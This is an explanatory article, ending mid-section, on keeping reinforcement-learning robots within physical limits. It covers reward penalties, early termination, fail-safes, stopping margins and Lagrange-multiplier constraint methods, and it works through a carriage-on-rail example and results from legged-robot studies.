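# Keeping learning robots within physical limits: reward penalties, early termination and fail-safes

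## How robots learn by trial and error, and three ways to bound them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error. After every step, the designer supplies a number, called the reward, that measures how well the program is doing, rather than writing out a solution to the task. A learning algorithm then adjusts the program to make the total reward as large as possible. Roboticists use the method for walking, grasping, flying and driving. A robot learning this way has to try movements whose results nobody has predicted, and a few of these can strip a gearbox, drive an arm into a wall or injure a person standing nearby. Engineers therefore limit the trials by adding penalties to the reward, ending a trial when something goes wrong, or fitting fail-safes that stop or override the robot whatever it has learned.

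### The learning loop

*Reinforcement Learning in Robotics* (Kober, Bagnell and Peters, 2013) explains the vocabulary with a robot that returns table tennis balls. The *state* describes the situation at one instant, here the position and velocity of the ball and of the robot's joints. The *action* is the controller's output, such as a torque for each motor. The algorithm learns the *policy*, the rule that maps state to action. The *reward* is a single number per step, which might increase for successful hits and decrease with energy use. Real robots rarely measure their state completely or without noise, so in practice the policy works from sensor readings and estimates.

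A move that pays well now can leave the robot badly placed a second later. For that reason the algorithm maximises the *return*, the sum of future rewards with later ones counted for less:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

Here π is the policy, E is the average over everything random in the robot and its surroundings, and γ is the *discount factor*, a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step before it arrives. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its original value. Kober and colleagues warn that a low discount factor produces greedy, short-sighted policies and can make a controller unstable. It also affects safety, because a crash many steps ahead barely changes the sum.

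Since the return lies in the future, many algorithms learn an estimate of it, called the *critic*. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The algorithm takes a recorded step and adds the reward the robot received to the critic's discounted estimate for the next state. It then moves the critic's estimate for the original state and action towards that total. Finally, it shifts the policy towards actions with higher estimates. These estimates can be badly wrong for states the robot has seldom visited, because the critic has little data on them.

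Training is usually divided into *episodes*. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* gives the examples of plays of a game and trips through a maze, each of which runs until it reaches a terminal state. A *reset* then returns the robot to a starting position for the next episode.

The robot also has to depart from the best behaviour found so far, which is called *exploration*, because the algorithm cannot rate an action well without some experience of it or of similar ones. The common method is crude, adding random noise, often drawn from a bell curve, to the action the policy chooses. Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021) identifies this kind of random variation as a cause of broken constraints on real machines. This is plausible, since the noise is the same size next to a wall as in open space.

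### What changes on real hardware

In a simulator, a fall does no damage and the next episode starts at once. Much of the theory of exploration relies on a similar assumption about the world. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, identify it as *ergodicity*, which means that some policy leads from any state to any other, so every mistake can eventually be repaired. The assumption does not hold for a helicopter that has crashed, and they argue that most physical systems would break before an algorithm built on it had explored to any reasonable extent. They contrast such an algorithm with a novice pilot of a model helicopter, who lifts it a few centimetres, sets it down, and for a while stays low enough to land it safely by cutting the power.

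They base their definition of safety on the pilot example. A policy is safe at level δ if the robot can return to its home state with probability at least δ whenever someone recalls it. Deciding whether any such policy exists is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known efficient method works in every case, so their algorithm enforces a stricter condition that a computer can check.

Damage can also build up without a crash. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which draws on its authors' grasping and walking experiments, describes how noise that is unrelated from one step to the next makes the motors jerk back and forth, which may damage gearboxes and actuators. A legged robot that hasn't yet learned to balance falls repeatedly. Another problem is *latency*, the delay between a sensor's measurement and the motor's resulting action, which ranges from milliseconds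 to seconds. Two algorithms that learned efficiently in simulation with no delay failed when the experimenters increased the delay. Latency also affects any safety rule that reacts to a measurement, because the robot has moved since the measurement was taken.

Resets are slow and involve people. According to *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, robot-learning experiments have usually had one operator closely watching one robot, stopping it when it looks unsafe and putting the scene back in order afterwards. In experiments by As and colleagues, a remote-controlled race car trained in episodes of 250 steps at 60 steps a second, so it drove for roughly four seconds before each manual reset.

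The number of trials multiplies all this. Deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks, often needs tens of millions of samples to produce a useful gait. Collecting them on a four-legged robot could take months, while a simulator can train the same kind of robot in two or three hours. With more data-efficient algorithms, robots have learned to walk from scratch on hardware using two hours of data, or in one case five minutes, but this is the exception. Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2024) that researchers typically trained the early walking policies for quadrupeds in simulation and then ran them on the robot with no further learning. They also found that several manufacturers, including Boston Dynamics, had reported using reinforcement learning in controlling their quadrupeds.

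Robots can make most of their dangerous trials harmlessly in simulation, but not all of them. No simulator reproduces friction, contact and wear exactly, and a policy that must adapt to the real machine has to keep exploring on it. In more than 100 training runs on a robot arm, a quadruped and the race car, As and colleagues found that continuing to train a simulated policy on hardware in the obvious way can make it worse. The critic, fitted to the simulator, overrates certain actions under the real dynamics. The policy then favours those actions, which take the robot into states where the critic is even less accurate, and the errors compound. Their remedy includes keeping earlier data in use and updating the policy less often than the critic. This problem matters for setting safety bounds, because a policy that behaves well when first transferred to the robot may behave worse an hour later.

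### A budget of violations, or a limit that always holds

The standard way to write safety into the learning problem is the *constrained Markov decision process*. A Markov decision process is the formal name for the loop above, with the added assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The constrained version adds a second quantity, the *cost* c, which the designer keeps separate from the reward. In the form that Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, give, simplified here to a single cost, the task is to find the policy that will

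maximise E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]  subject to  E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

where sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, and d is the budget. The cost might be 1 for every step on which a joint exceeds its torque limit and 0 otherwise.

The E on the cost side matters a great deal. It makes the constraint a statement about averages. Leave discounting aside and suppose the budget is five violating steps per episode. A policy that behaves perfectly in 99 episodes and then spends 500 steps beyond the limit in the hundredth meets that budget exactly. Kushwaha and Biron say outright that the expected-cost constraint is weaker than a limit that holds at every step, which one would write as

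c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ w  for every step t

with w as the largest cost allowed on any one step.

Many limits on robots are of this stricter sort. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot holding a glass, which it may release only over a stable surface. A single bad release can break the glass, even if the robot's average is good. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, make the same distinction between "budget" tasks, where some cost is tolerable, and "binary" tasks, where a single violation makes the whole run unsafe. The two are equivalent when the budget is zero, because if costs are never negative and their average is zero, violations have probability zero. But a learner that estimates the average from a finite number of episodes can't confirm that it is zero.

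The *chance constraint* lies between these and caps the probability that an episode contains any violation. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) compare seven such formulations in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* and use a simple inequality to connect the chance constraint with the budget. The probability of at least one violation can never exceed the expected number of violations. An undiscounted budget of 0.01 violating steps per episode therefore guarantees that at most one episode in a hundred contains a violation, while a budget of five could allow violations in every episode. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) likewise note in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a suitable cost can imply a chance constraint but that the two are not equivalent.

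Researchers still mostly use the budget. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) describes it as the version that most methods for safe learning during live interaction solve. One reason is that the cost then has the same mathematical form as the return, so the same algorithms can estimate both. Some studies impose both kinds of limit. One of them, *MDPO* (2026), which covers dexterous manipulation, notes that loosening the cumulative budget may improve performance on the task but make violations at individual steps more likely.

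A policy that is safe at the end of training may have passed through unsafe versions along the way. Zhao and colleagues separate methods that reach safety only once learning has settled down from methods that keep every intermediate policy safe. Soft penalties are in the first group. Methods in the second group need either a good deal of prior knowledge about the robot or more cautious exploration from a starting policy already known to be safe. Mestres and colleagues prove that, with such a starting policy, there is a high probability that every later policy exceeds the constraint by no more than a small amount, which depends on the bias in the algorithm's estimates and the number of trial runs used for each update. They trained policies in simulation and ran them directly on a humanoid and a small drone, but they say that the practical version does not meet all the assumptions of the proof.

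### Where each bound acts

A *penalty* reduces the reward for any step in which the robot nears or crosses a limit, but it does not stop the arm. The penalty lowers the return from crossing the limit, the critic's estimates fall too, and over many updates the policy shifts to other actions. If crossing the limit adds more reward than the penalty subtracts, the policy will go on crossing it.

*Termination* ends the episode when the robot crosses the limit, and the learner counts no reward from then on. The deterrent is the loss of all the future reward the robot could still have earned. If an episode ends only because time ran out, the learner should still count an estimate of the reward that would have followed.

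A *fail-safe* limits or stops the machine's motion independently of the learned policy, by replacing a command before it reaches the motors, applying a brake or cutting the power. The grasping experiments in *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* used two fail-safes that needed no training data. The software rejected any proposed action that would take the arm outside the space above the bin, and a force sensor at the wrist stopped the motion on impact.

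A penalty or a termination changes the robot's behaviour only after the robot has met the limit and the algorithm has recorded the event and updated the policy. A newly initialised policy has had no such updates, so only the fail-safe protects the robot on the first trial. Training in simulation reduces this problem, because the policy can run through thousands of penalised and terminated episodes before it controls a motor, but this protection depends on the simulated limits matching the real ones.

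Early termination ends a training episode but does not physically stop the robot. In a simulator, ending the episode resets the robot to its starting position. On hardware, the program can end the episode while the arm is still moving at full speed, and a fail-safe has to bring the arm to rest, even if one line of code triggers both. If a stop doesn't appear in the reward or the episode record, the learner has no clear reason to avoid it, and the policy may trigger the same stop repeatedly, wearing out the brake.

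### A carriage on a rail

A deliberately simple machine makes it possible to put numbers on all of this. A motor drives a carriage along a straight horizontal rail. The state is the carriage's position and velocity, the action is the motor command, and the reward favours reaching target positions quickly. Kushwaha and Biron use a close relative as their running example, a cart that balances a pole while staying within a bounded stretch of track. The carriage here has no pole, and its values are illustrative:

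| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| End stops | −1.0 m and +1.0 m from the centre of the rail |
| Top speed | 1 m/s |
| Braking deceleration | 4 m/s² |
| Control step | 20 ms |
| Total reaction delay | 60 ms |
| Discount factor | 0.99 |

The control step is the interval at which the policy reads the sensors and issues a new command. The reaction delay is the time between the carriage reaching a given position and the brakes taking hold in response. It includes measurement, computation, communication and the motor's response. During this delay, the carriage continues its previous motion. The end stops are solid, and hitting one at speed causes damage, so every bound has to act before the carriage reaches them.

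## Choosing the limits and the safety margin

There is one obvious way to damage the carriage, running it into an end stop, so the length of the rail sets the limit. Most robots can be damaged in more ways. Before a program can check for them, an engineer has to identify the physical quantities that lead to damage, find a sensor that measures each one in time to prevent it, and choose the value that should trigger a response.

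### Quantities, sensors and delays

In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) trained seven different legged robots with limits on the angle, speed and torque of every joint, the height and tilt of the body, and contact between the ground and any part other than the feet. An arm also needs limits on contact force and on where its hand may move. Motors that work hard for long periods need a temperature limit.

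Joint angle is the easiest to measure, because an encoder on the motor or joint reads it directly. On the legged robot in *SLIM* (2025), reading the motor sensors took about 3 ms, but a reading may take much longer to reach the program that needs it. In *Toward Real-Time VLAs*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured the delays on a robot by making its joints oscillate gently and comparing the timing of commands, motion and feedback. The joint readings arrived about 26 ms after the motion they described, and the robot took about 15 ms to follow a command. Waiting for the next control step can add up to 20 ms, which brings the total to at most about 62 ms, close to the carriage's 60 ms.

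Speed and torque values are often estimates. The motors of the humanoid in *Learning Bipedal Locomotion on Gear-Driven Humanoid Robot Using Foot-Mounted IMUs* (2025) do not provide speed readings, so its software calculates speed from the change in encoder position over 1 ms. An error of 0.001 radians in that change becomes a speed error of 1 radian per second, so noise would trip a speed limit set close to normal working speeds. Filtering smooths the signal but delays it further. *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion* (Ségas, Opra and colleagues, 2026) uses a torque estimate based on motor current for the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot.

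An inertial measurement unit, which combines gyroscopes and accelerometers, measures body tilt. In *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion*, Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues (2026) used units on a humanoid that took between 200 and 1,050 readings a second, or at least one every 5 ms. Force readings can arrive just as quickly. Franka Robotics' *Datasheet Franka Research 3* (2026) lists force among the signals that this research arm monitors, and the arm's control interface runs at 1,000 cycles a second. But a force sensor gives no warning before contact, because the force is zero until the arm touches something. A force limit therefore needs a speed limit too, since the arm keeps pressing during the reaction delay.

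For a workspace limit on an arm, the software calculates the hand's position from the joint angles, so the result is about as late as the encoder readings. Locating a walking robot in a room, or an object on a table, takes a camera or a tracking system. Wu and colleagues measured a delay of about 50 ms between a camera taking an image and the program receiving it. *UMI on Legs* (2024) reports 8 ms for a motion-capture system and 140 ms for tracking with a phone. A robot moving at 1 m/s covers 14 cm in 140 ms.

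A motor's current temperature is a poor guide to whether the robot can sustain its gait, because motors heat slowly. The Go2 shuts down when any motor reaches about 86 °C, but its motors take tens of minutes to warm up. Ségas and colleagues calculate that an extra 10 W of heating raises a motor's temperature by about half a degree in 20 seconds and raises the temperature at which it eventually settles by roughly 20 degrees. *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot* (2026) requires that a motor near its temperature threshold get no hotter. Ségas and colleagues instead limit the settling temperature, which they predict from recent torques and joint speeds. Their thermal model predicted the Go2's motor temperatures with a typical error of about 1 °C on runs they had not used to fit it.

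Some limits that are easy to write into a simulator are hard to check on a real robot. When Kim and colleagues tested their policies outdoors, they checked only the joint angles, speeds and torques, which the robot's sensors reported directly.

### The stopping distance

A threshold has to leave enough room for the robot to stop before damage begins. For the carriage, that room has two parts, the distance it covers during the reaction delay and the distance it covers while braking:

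d = v·t + v² / (2a)

Here v is the speed, t the reaction delay and a the braking deceleration. At top speed this gives

d = 1 × 0.06 + 1² / (2 × 4) = 0.06 + 0.125 = 0.185 m

The end stop is at 1.0 m, so the threshold must be at 0.815 m or less. A threshold at 0.80 m leaves only 15 mm to spare. An extra 15 ms of delay would use up that margin, and so would a heavier carriage, because the same brakes would slow it less sharply.

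The formula should use the longest delay that can occur, since an average delay would leave too little room about half the time. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends measuring both the delay and its variation on the robot and reproducing them in simulation. Many simulators advance only after the policy has returned an action, so computation takes no simulated time. If the simulator leaves out the other delays too, the simulated carriage stops within 0.125 m and a threshold at 0.87 m looks safe. On the real rail, the same threshold would let the carriage hit the end stop at about 0.66 m/s.

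A wider margin protects against such mistakes but leaves the policy less rail to use. The table shows this trade-off for a carriage travelling at 1 m/s. Braking is fixed at 4 m/s² in the third column, and the delay is fixed at 60 ms in the fourth.

| Thresholds | Usable rail | Longest delay that still allows a stop | Weakest braking that still allows a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.80 m | 1.6 m (80%) | 75 ms | 3.6 m/s² |
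| ±0.70 m | 1.4 m (70%) | 175 ms | 2.1 m/s² |
| ±0.60 m | 1.2 m (60%) | 275 ms | 1.5 m/s² |

Moving from ±0.80 m to ±0.70 m looks like a good bargain here, unless the task has targets near the ends of the rail.

The loss compounds on a robot with several joints. Franka Robotics' *Control Interface Specification and Robot Limits* gives the full range of each of the Research 3's seven joints and also suggests a simpler set of fixed position and speed limits. For the first joint, it suggests ±2.35 radians instead of ±2.90. Each joint loses between 11% and 21% of its range. Multiplying the seven remaining fractions together leaves only about 30% of the possible combinations of joint angles.

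### States from which a stop is still possible

The 0.80 m threshold works because it assumes the worst-case speed. It wastes rail when the carriage is slow, but moving it outwards to recover some of that rail would be dangerous when the carriage is fast. For example, a carriage at 0.90 m moving towards the end stop at 0.5 m/s needs 0.061 m to stop, so it stops at 0.961 m. At 1 m/s, a carriage in the same position will hit the end stop at about 0.82 m/s, whatever the controller does. Both carriages are inside the limits when measured, and a rule based on position alone cannot distinguish between them.

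Control theorists call a state *viable* if some sequence of actions keeps the robot within its limits from then on. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Viability-Preserving Passive Torque Control*, distinguish it from a state that is merely *feasible*, meaning within the limits now. For a carriage at position x moving towards the right-hand end stop at speed v, the viable states are those with

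x + 0.06v + v²/8 ≤ 1

and the left-hand side of the rail mirrors this. If the carriage is still gaining speed, v has to be the speed it will have reached when the brakes take hold. The boundary is a curve in position and speed, along which the permitted speed falls as the carriage nears the end.

Franka Robotics builds a similar curve into its arm. A joint's permitted speed depends on the square root of twice the available deceleration times the remaining angle, minus a fixed allowance. With the published values, the first joint can move at its full 2.62 radians per second until it is about 0.90 radians from its limit. At 0.1 radians from the limit, it can approach at only 0.44 radians per second. The curve keeps most of the range that fixed limits give up, but the controller has to know the joint's speed as well as its position.

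An arm can also hit itself or a nearby object, and the boundary between safe and unsafe states then has no simple formula. Zhang and colleagues use a cautious test that counts a state as safe only if the arm can brake every joint as hard as possible and come to rest without touching anything. This rejects some states from which a better manoeuvre could avoid a collision. To apply the test to self-collision quickly enough for control, they simulated the braking from three million combinations of joint position and speed and trained a neural network on the results. The network classified 99.27% of test states correctly and recognised 99.74% of the safe ones. At least 0.47% of all test states were therefore unsafe ones that it labelled safe. Because most of its errors were in this dangerous direction, a learned boundary like this needs its own margin.

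*VBOC* (2023) proves that if an arm is strong enough to hold itself up in any position and is viable at one set of joint speeds, it is also viable at any fraction of those speeds from the same position. The arm can follow the same path more slowly, using torques between those needed for the fast motion and those needed to hold still. A legged robot has no such guarantee, since it can lock every joint and still topple.

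### Where the thresholds come from

Manufacturer ratings are the easiest source of limits. Kim and colleagues took their joint speed and torque ranges automatically from the robot description file, a standard file that lists a robot's parts and their limits. Ratings apply to only one model, however. Franka's older arm allows a hand speed of 1.7 m/s and an acceleration of 13 m/s², while the Research 3 allows 3 m/s and 9 m/s², so settings copied from either arm to the other could exceed a limit. Ratings also cover only the robot itself. The maker of an arm cannot know where the customer's table is, and a legged robot can fall over with every joint well within its rating.

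Recorded motion fills part of that gap. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, drew an arm's workspace box around positions recorded under human control, and Panchal and colleagues based their joint limits on the measured motion of a working humanoid controller. Kim and colleagues chose the hip range for Atlas, a two-legged robot, after watching videos of it walking. Such limits suit the task from the start, but they mark where a previous operator or controller went, which may be far from where damage begins. They can forbid a harmless movement that would have worked better. They can also permit a harmful one, because a box built from separate ranges has corners that the recorded motion never reached.

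The physics of the failure gives a threshold that relates directly to the damage. For a legged robot, the failure is usually a fall, and the theory for it is *capturability*. Someone who gets a light push can stand firm, while a harder push takes a step to absorb, or several. Koolen (2011), in *Capturability-Based Analysis and Control of Legged Locomotion*, defines N-step capturability as the ability to come to a stop without falling in N steps or fewer. The related *capture point* is the spot on the ground where the robot must step to come to rest, as *Dynamic Walking* (2020) explains. If the feet already cover that spot, the robot can stop without stepping at all. In the simplest model, which treats the body as a weight on a massless leg at constant height h, the capture point lies ahead of the body by

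v·√(h/g)

where v is the body's horizontal speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. A body 0.3 m above the ground and moving sideways at 0.5 m/s has its capture point about 9 cm to the side. If the robot can't get a foot there, it needs more than one step or it falls. The idea grew out of viability, according to *Quadruped Capturability and Push Recovery via a Switched-Systems Characterization of Dynamic Balance* (2022), and the lesson about speed carries over. A robot leaning by 10 degrees and tipping fast may be past saving, while one leaning by 15 degrees and swinging back is not.

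Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, used this theory to decide when a recovery controller should take over from a learning policy. For the Unitree A1, a 12.7 kg four-legged robot, they chose starting limits that kept the capture point within 0.1 m, then adjusted them on the real robot while it took random actions. With the resulting limits, the recovery controller takes over if the body leaves a height range of 0.2 to 0.3 m, tilts forwards, backwards or sideways by more than 0.26 radians (15 degrees), moves sideways faster than 0.5 m/s or rolls faster than 0.5 radians per second. They counted a fall only when the height dropped below 0.1 m, so the lower height limit left 0.1 m in which to recover.

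In *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World* (Yang, 2022), researchers halved the permitted sideways speed and roll rate for a simulated four-legged robot learning to walk with its left and right feet close together. Falls dropped from 335 to 275, but the results varied so much between the five runs that this could be chance. The reward dropped from 1,575 to 677, much more than it varied between runs, and the recovery controller took over more than twice as often. Past a certain point, then, a wider safety margin mostly stops the robot from learning the task. The team acknowledges tuning some of the switching settings by rule of thumb.

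An engineer will probably need all of these sources. A sensible order is to start from the ratings, tighten them wherever the physics implies failure before a rating is reached, and then use recordings to check that the robot can still do the task within the limits.

### Hard limits and soft limits

A *hard limit*, such as the carriage's end stop, must hold at every step. A robot may briefly cross a *soft limit* while it learns, because the harm is small or builds up over time. For example, motor heating grows with the square of the torque but takes minutes to matter, so a leg motor can exceed the torque it can sustain continuously for the second it takes to climb a step. The same quantity can have both kinds of limit. Torque also has a peak above which gear teeth break, and a robot should not cross that even for one control step.

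Franka Robotics makes a similar distinction for commands sent to its arm. The arm aborts the motion immediately if a command breaks a "necessary" condition, such as a joint's range. If the command breaks only a "recommended" condition, the controller adjusts the movement and continues, so the arm doesn't follow the commanded path exactly.

Kim and colleagues capped how often the robot could cross each of their joint limits. They would ideally have set the cap at zero, but found that difficult to achieve with a policy that acts partly at random, so they allowed 2.5%. In about 25 minutes of outdoor walking, joint angles were outside the chosen range 0.7% of the time, or roughly ten seconds per joint. That is acceptable if the range ends before the joint hits its own frame, but far too much if the two points coincide. A designer who trains with such a cap should therefore place the soft limit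 (the end of the chosen range) inside the hard one (where the joint hits the frame), with at least the stopping distance between them.

Whether a limit is soft or hard also depends on where the robot trains. In simulation, even the end stop can be a soft limit, but it becomes a hard limit again once the policy controls a real motor.

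## Penalising limit violations in the reward

Once an engineer has chosen the thresholds, the simplest way to teach a robot to respect them is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever it exceeds one. Penalties can also discourage rough movements. Algorithms that maximise the task reward alone often settle on control signals that swing rapidly between extremes. Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Value constrained model-free continuous control* that such signals can increase wear and waste energy.

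The general form is

r = r_task − w₁p₁ − w₂p₂ − …

where each p measures how far the robot has strayed with respect to one limit, and each w is the weight that the designer gives it. Menlo's *reinforcement learning reward design*, which covers a humanoid called Asimov, includes a penalty on excessive ground forces, to discourage stomping and spare the robot the impacts. Weights for different quantities are hard to compare because they depend on the units. Lee, Schroth and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Constrained Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Legged Locomotion*, used a weight of 10 for joint angles, 0.1 for joint speeds and 0.01 for torques. A joint that turns 1 radian past its range is in far more trouble than one that exceeds its torque limit by 1 newton metre.

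### The shape of a penalty

The designer also has to decide how the penalty varies with the size of the violation. The table compares four penalty shapes for the carriage, with the threshold at 0.80 m. The weights are illustrative and make the first three penalties equal at 0.90 m.

| Position | Fixed charge | Proportional to the excess | Square of the excess | Barrier starting at 0.70 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
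| 0.75 m | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.79 m | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 0.81 m | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1.21 |
| 0.90 m | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

A fixed penalty strongly discourages even the smallest crossing, but it is the same per step for an excess of 10 cm as for 1 cm. Squaring the excess penalises large violations heavily but small ones hardly at all, so training does little to discourage the small ones. A *barrier* penalty starts to rise before the robot reaches the limit, so the algorithm can learn from it without a violation. However, it also gives the carriage a small penalty for every step spent at a safe target at 0.75 m.

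Lee and colleagues tested three of these shapes on a simulated ANYmal C, a four-legged robot, with a joint speed limit of 6 radians per second. They used them as costs in a constrained algorithm rather than as deductions from the reward, but the same reasoning about small and large violations applies. The fixed cost led to an average of 0.53 violations per episode, the proportional cost to 0.83 and the squared cost to 2.77, but the violations with the squared cost were over a third smaller than with the fixed cost. The results varied widely around these averages. Lee and colleagues suggest using a fixed cost where any violation does damage, and a squared cost where the damage depends on the size of the excess.

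The designer can apply a penalty of any shape to the predicted stopping point, x + 0.06v + v²/8, instead of the position. A fast approach then incurs a penalty while the carriage still has room to brake.

### A penalty is a price

Suppose that running close to the end of the rail earns the carriage 0.2 more per step than a cautious run, and that it crosses the threshold on 1% of those steps. If each crossing costs P, the close run pays an average of 0.01 × P per step. It is still the better choice as long as

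0.01 × P < 0.2, or P < 20

With any penalty below 20, the policy that earns the most reward still risks crossing the threshold, and at 50 steps a second it crosses about every two seconds. A penalty of 10 is half of what the designer needs, even though it is 50 times the gain of 0.2.

Raising the penalty to 30 makes this particular run score lower than the cautious one, but it doesn't rule out violations, because a penalty only reduces the reward for crossing the limit. The carriage could stay slightly further from the end, earn 0.15 more per step than the cautious run and cross the limit on 0.3% of steps. Penalties would then average 0.09 per step, leaving it 0.06 per step ahead of the cautious run.

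The right penalty is hard to choose because the designer doesn't know the crossing rate in advance. That rate depends on the exploration noise and on a policy that keeps changing. Rare crossings need the largest penalties. If the carriage crosses on one step in 10,000, the same gain of 0.2 calls for a penalty above 2,000. Discounting also raises the required penalty when the gain comes first. If the carriage earns its reward now and crosses the threshold a second (50 steps) later, a discount factor of 0.99 shrinks the penalty to 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, of its value. The break-even penalty then rises from 20 to about 33.

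Lee and colleagues' experiments show how the size of the penalty affects violations. One of the algorithms they tested, penalised proximal policy optimisation (P3O), subtracts a fixed weight times the amount by which the expected cost exceeds its budget. The budget in these experiments was zero, so this works much like a fixed penalty for every violation. The table gives the results for finished policies under the same joint speed limit.

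| Penalty weight | Violations per episode | Task reward per episode |
|---|---|---|
| None | 533 | 25.0 |
| 1 | 62 | 25.2 |
| 10 | 5.2 | 25.2 |
| 30 | 3.0 | 24.9 |
| 60 | 1.3 | 24.7 |
| 120 | 0.96 | 24.1 |

Even a small weight removed most of the violations without visibly reducing task performance. Doubling the weight from 60 to 120 removed only about a quarter of the remaining violations, and the number never reached zero. A variant that rescales the reward and cost estimates to the same spread reduced violations to 0.49 on the first attempt, with a weight of 1. Rescaling makes the weight independent of the units, which saves much of the search for a suitable value, but the penalty still only discourages violations and does not rule them out.

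The team also compared penalties with constraints on a real four-legged robot with wheels for feet. In the penalty version, exceeding a joint's speed limit by 1 radian per second reduced the reward by 0.1 per step, while following the commanded speed and turning rate earned up to 2, so small violations had little effect on the reward. When the robot drove over a 20 cm block, the policy trained with penalties sped up before stepping down and broke the speed and torque limits more often. The policy trained with constraints slowed down first, although its joints still exceeded the speed limit in two short peaks. Neither policy endangered the robot, because the researchers had set the limit at 6 radians per second and the joints could reach about 8. The comparison does not show whether heavier penalties would have done as well.

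### When the penalty is too large

Setting a very large penalty from the start can stop the robot from learning the task. Suppose an untrained policy moves clumsily, earning a reward of 0.1 per step but crossing the limit on 5% of steps. With a penalty of 20 per violation, moving loses an average of 0.9 per step while standing still loses nothing, so the algorithm learns to stand still. The robot then never practises enough to find a skilled policy that earns 0.5 per step and crosses the limit on only 0.1% of steps, which would average 0.48 per step under the same penalty.

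In several of Lee and colleagues' runs, with some settings of two algorithms, the average number of violations fell to between 0.02 and 0.11 per episode, but the task reward also fell, from about 25 to between 1.7 and 4.6. A robot can obey a joint speed limit by hardly moving its legs, so a violation rate means little without the task performance beside it. The researchers also noticed that enforcing constraints made training settle too early, so they began with a low penalty weight and doubled it over roughly 1,700 updates. This works in simulation, where early violations do no harm, but on hardware it makes the penalty weakest early in training, when the policy is least skilled.

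Tuning several penalties at once is even harder, because changing one weight alters the effect of the others. Kim and colleagues worked through an example with a simulated four-legged robot that hit the ground with its body, slipped and failed to trot. Using penalties alone, they needed nine rounds of training. They raised the weight on body contact from 1 to 100 to 10,000 before the contacts stopped, and then did the same for slipping. A slipping weight of 10,000 cut the reward for forward speed from 0.96 to 0.78, so they reduced that weight to 1,000. Adding a penalty for the wrong gait then made the slipping slightly worse again.

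Using constraints instead of penalties solved the same three problems in three rounds and kept more of the forward speed. An engineer can choose a constraint such as "feet slip at no more than 0.1 m/s on average" directly, whereas a penalty weight of 1,000 has no physical meaning. The difference between nine rounds with penalties and three with constraints slightly overstates the advantage of constraints, since a more experienced tuner might not have started the weight at 1 and moved in steps of a hundred.

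The advantage of constraints was clearer when Kim and colleagues changed robots. They tuned a reward with twelve terms for their own robot, Raibo, and applied it to the ANYmal C, which weighs twice as much. The ANYmal C followed commands poorly and held its hips far from their normal position. The sizes of the penalty terms had changed with the robot's mass and build, so the coefficients tuned for Raibo no longer balanced them. The version with constraints transferred well, needing only an automatic adjustment for the robot's mass.

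### Letting the algorithm set the weight

A constraint still has to influence the policy somehow, and most methods turn it back into a penalty whose weight the algorithm chooses. The oldest approach uses a *Lagrange multiplier*, a weight λ that rises while the robot exceeds its cost budget and falls while it stays below. Researchers call this family of methods *primal-dual optimisation* (PDO), because it alternates between improving the policy and adjusting the multiplier:

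1. The robot runs the current policy for a batch of episodes and records rewards and costs.
2. The algorithm estimates the expected total cost, J_C, and compares it with the budget d.
3. It improves the policy using the reward minus λ times the cost.
4. It updates the multiplier, λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_C − d)), where α sets how fast λ can change, and then starts again.

If the process settles, λ ends up just large enough to keep the policy within its violation budget. The designer doesn't have to guess the crossing rate or the value of the risk, because the observed violations show whether λ is too low.

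That is also the method's weakness on hardware. The carriage that gains 0.2 per step by crossing the threshold on 1% of steps crosses it ten times in a 1,000-step episode. If one crossing is allowed per episode, α is 0.1, λ starts at zero and there is no discounting, each update raises λ by 0.1 × (10 − 1) = 0.9. λ therefore needs 23 updates to pass 20, the value at which the penalty cancels the gain. With ten episodes per update, the carriage crosses the threshold 2,300 times before the penalty outweighs the gain. These crossings are harmless in a simulator, but on the real rail each one uses up part of the margin before the end stop.

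Starting λ higher or raising it faster reduces this delay but brings back the risk of a robot that won't move. In Lee and colleagues' tests, the multiplier method reached about one violation per episode and a good task reward after five rounds of tuning, with a starting weight of about 0.24 by their conversion formula. A weight of about 0.47 had ruined task performance.

The multiplier λ may also take many updates to shrink after the policy has returned to its budget, and meanwhile the algorithm sacrifices reward for safety it already has, as Xu, Liang and Lan (2020) note in *CRPO*. In their tests, the cost swung above and below its limit. With a budget of zero, λ can never fall, because the measured cost is never negative and so every update either raises λ or leaves it unchanged. Someone who wants no violations therefore has to stop the multiplier by hand or accept that it will keep rising.

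### Barriers on the budget

*Interior-point policy optimisation* (IPO) raises the price before the robot has spent its budget. In the form that Kim and colleagues use, the algorithm maximises

J_R + log(d − J_C) / t

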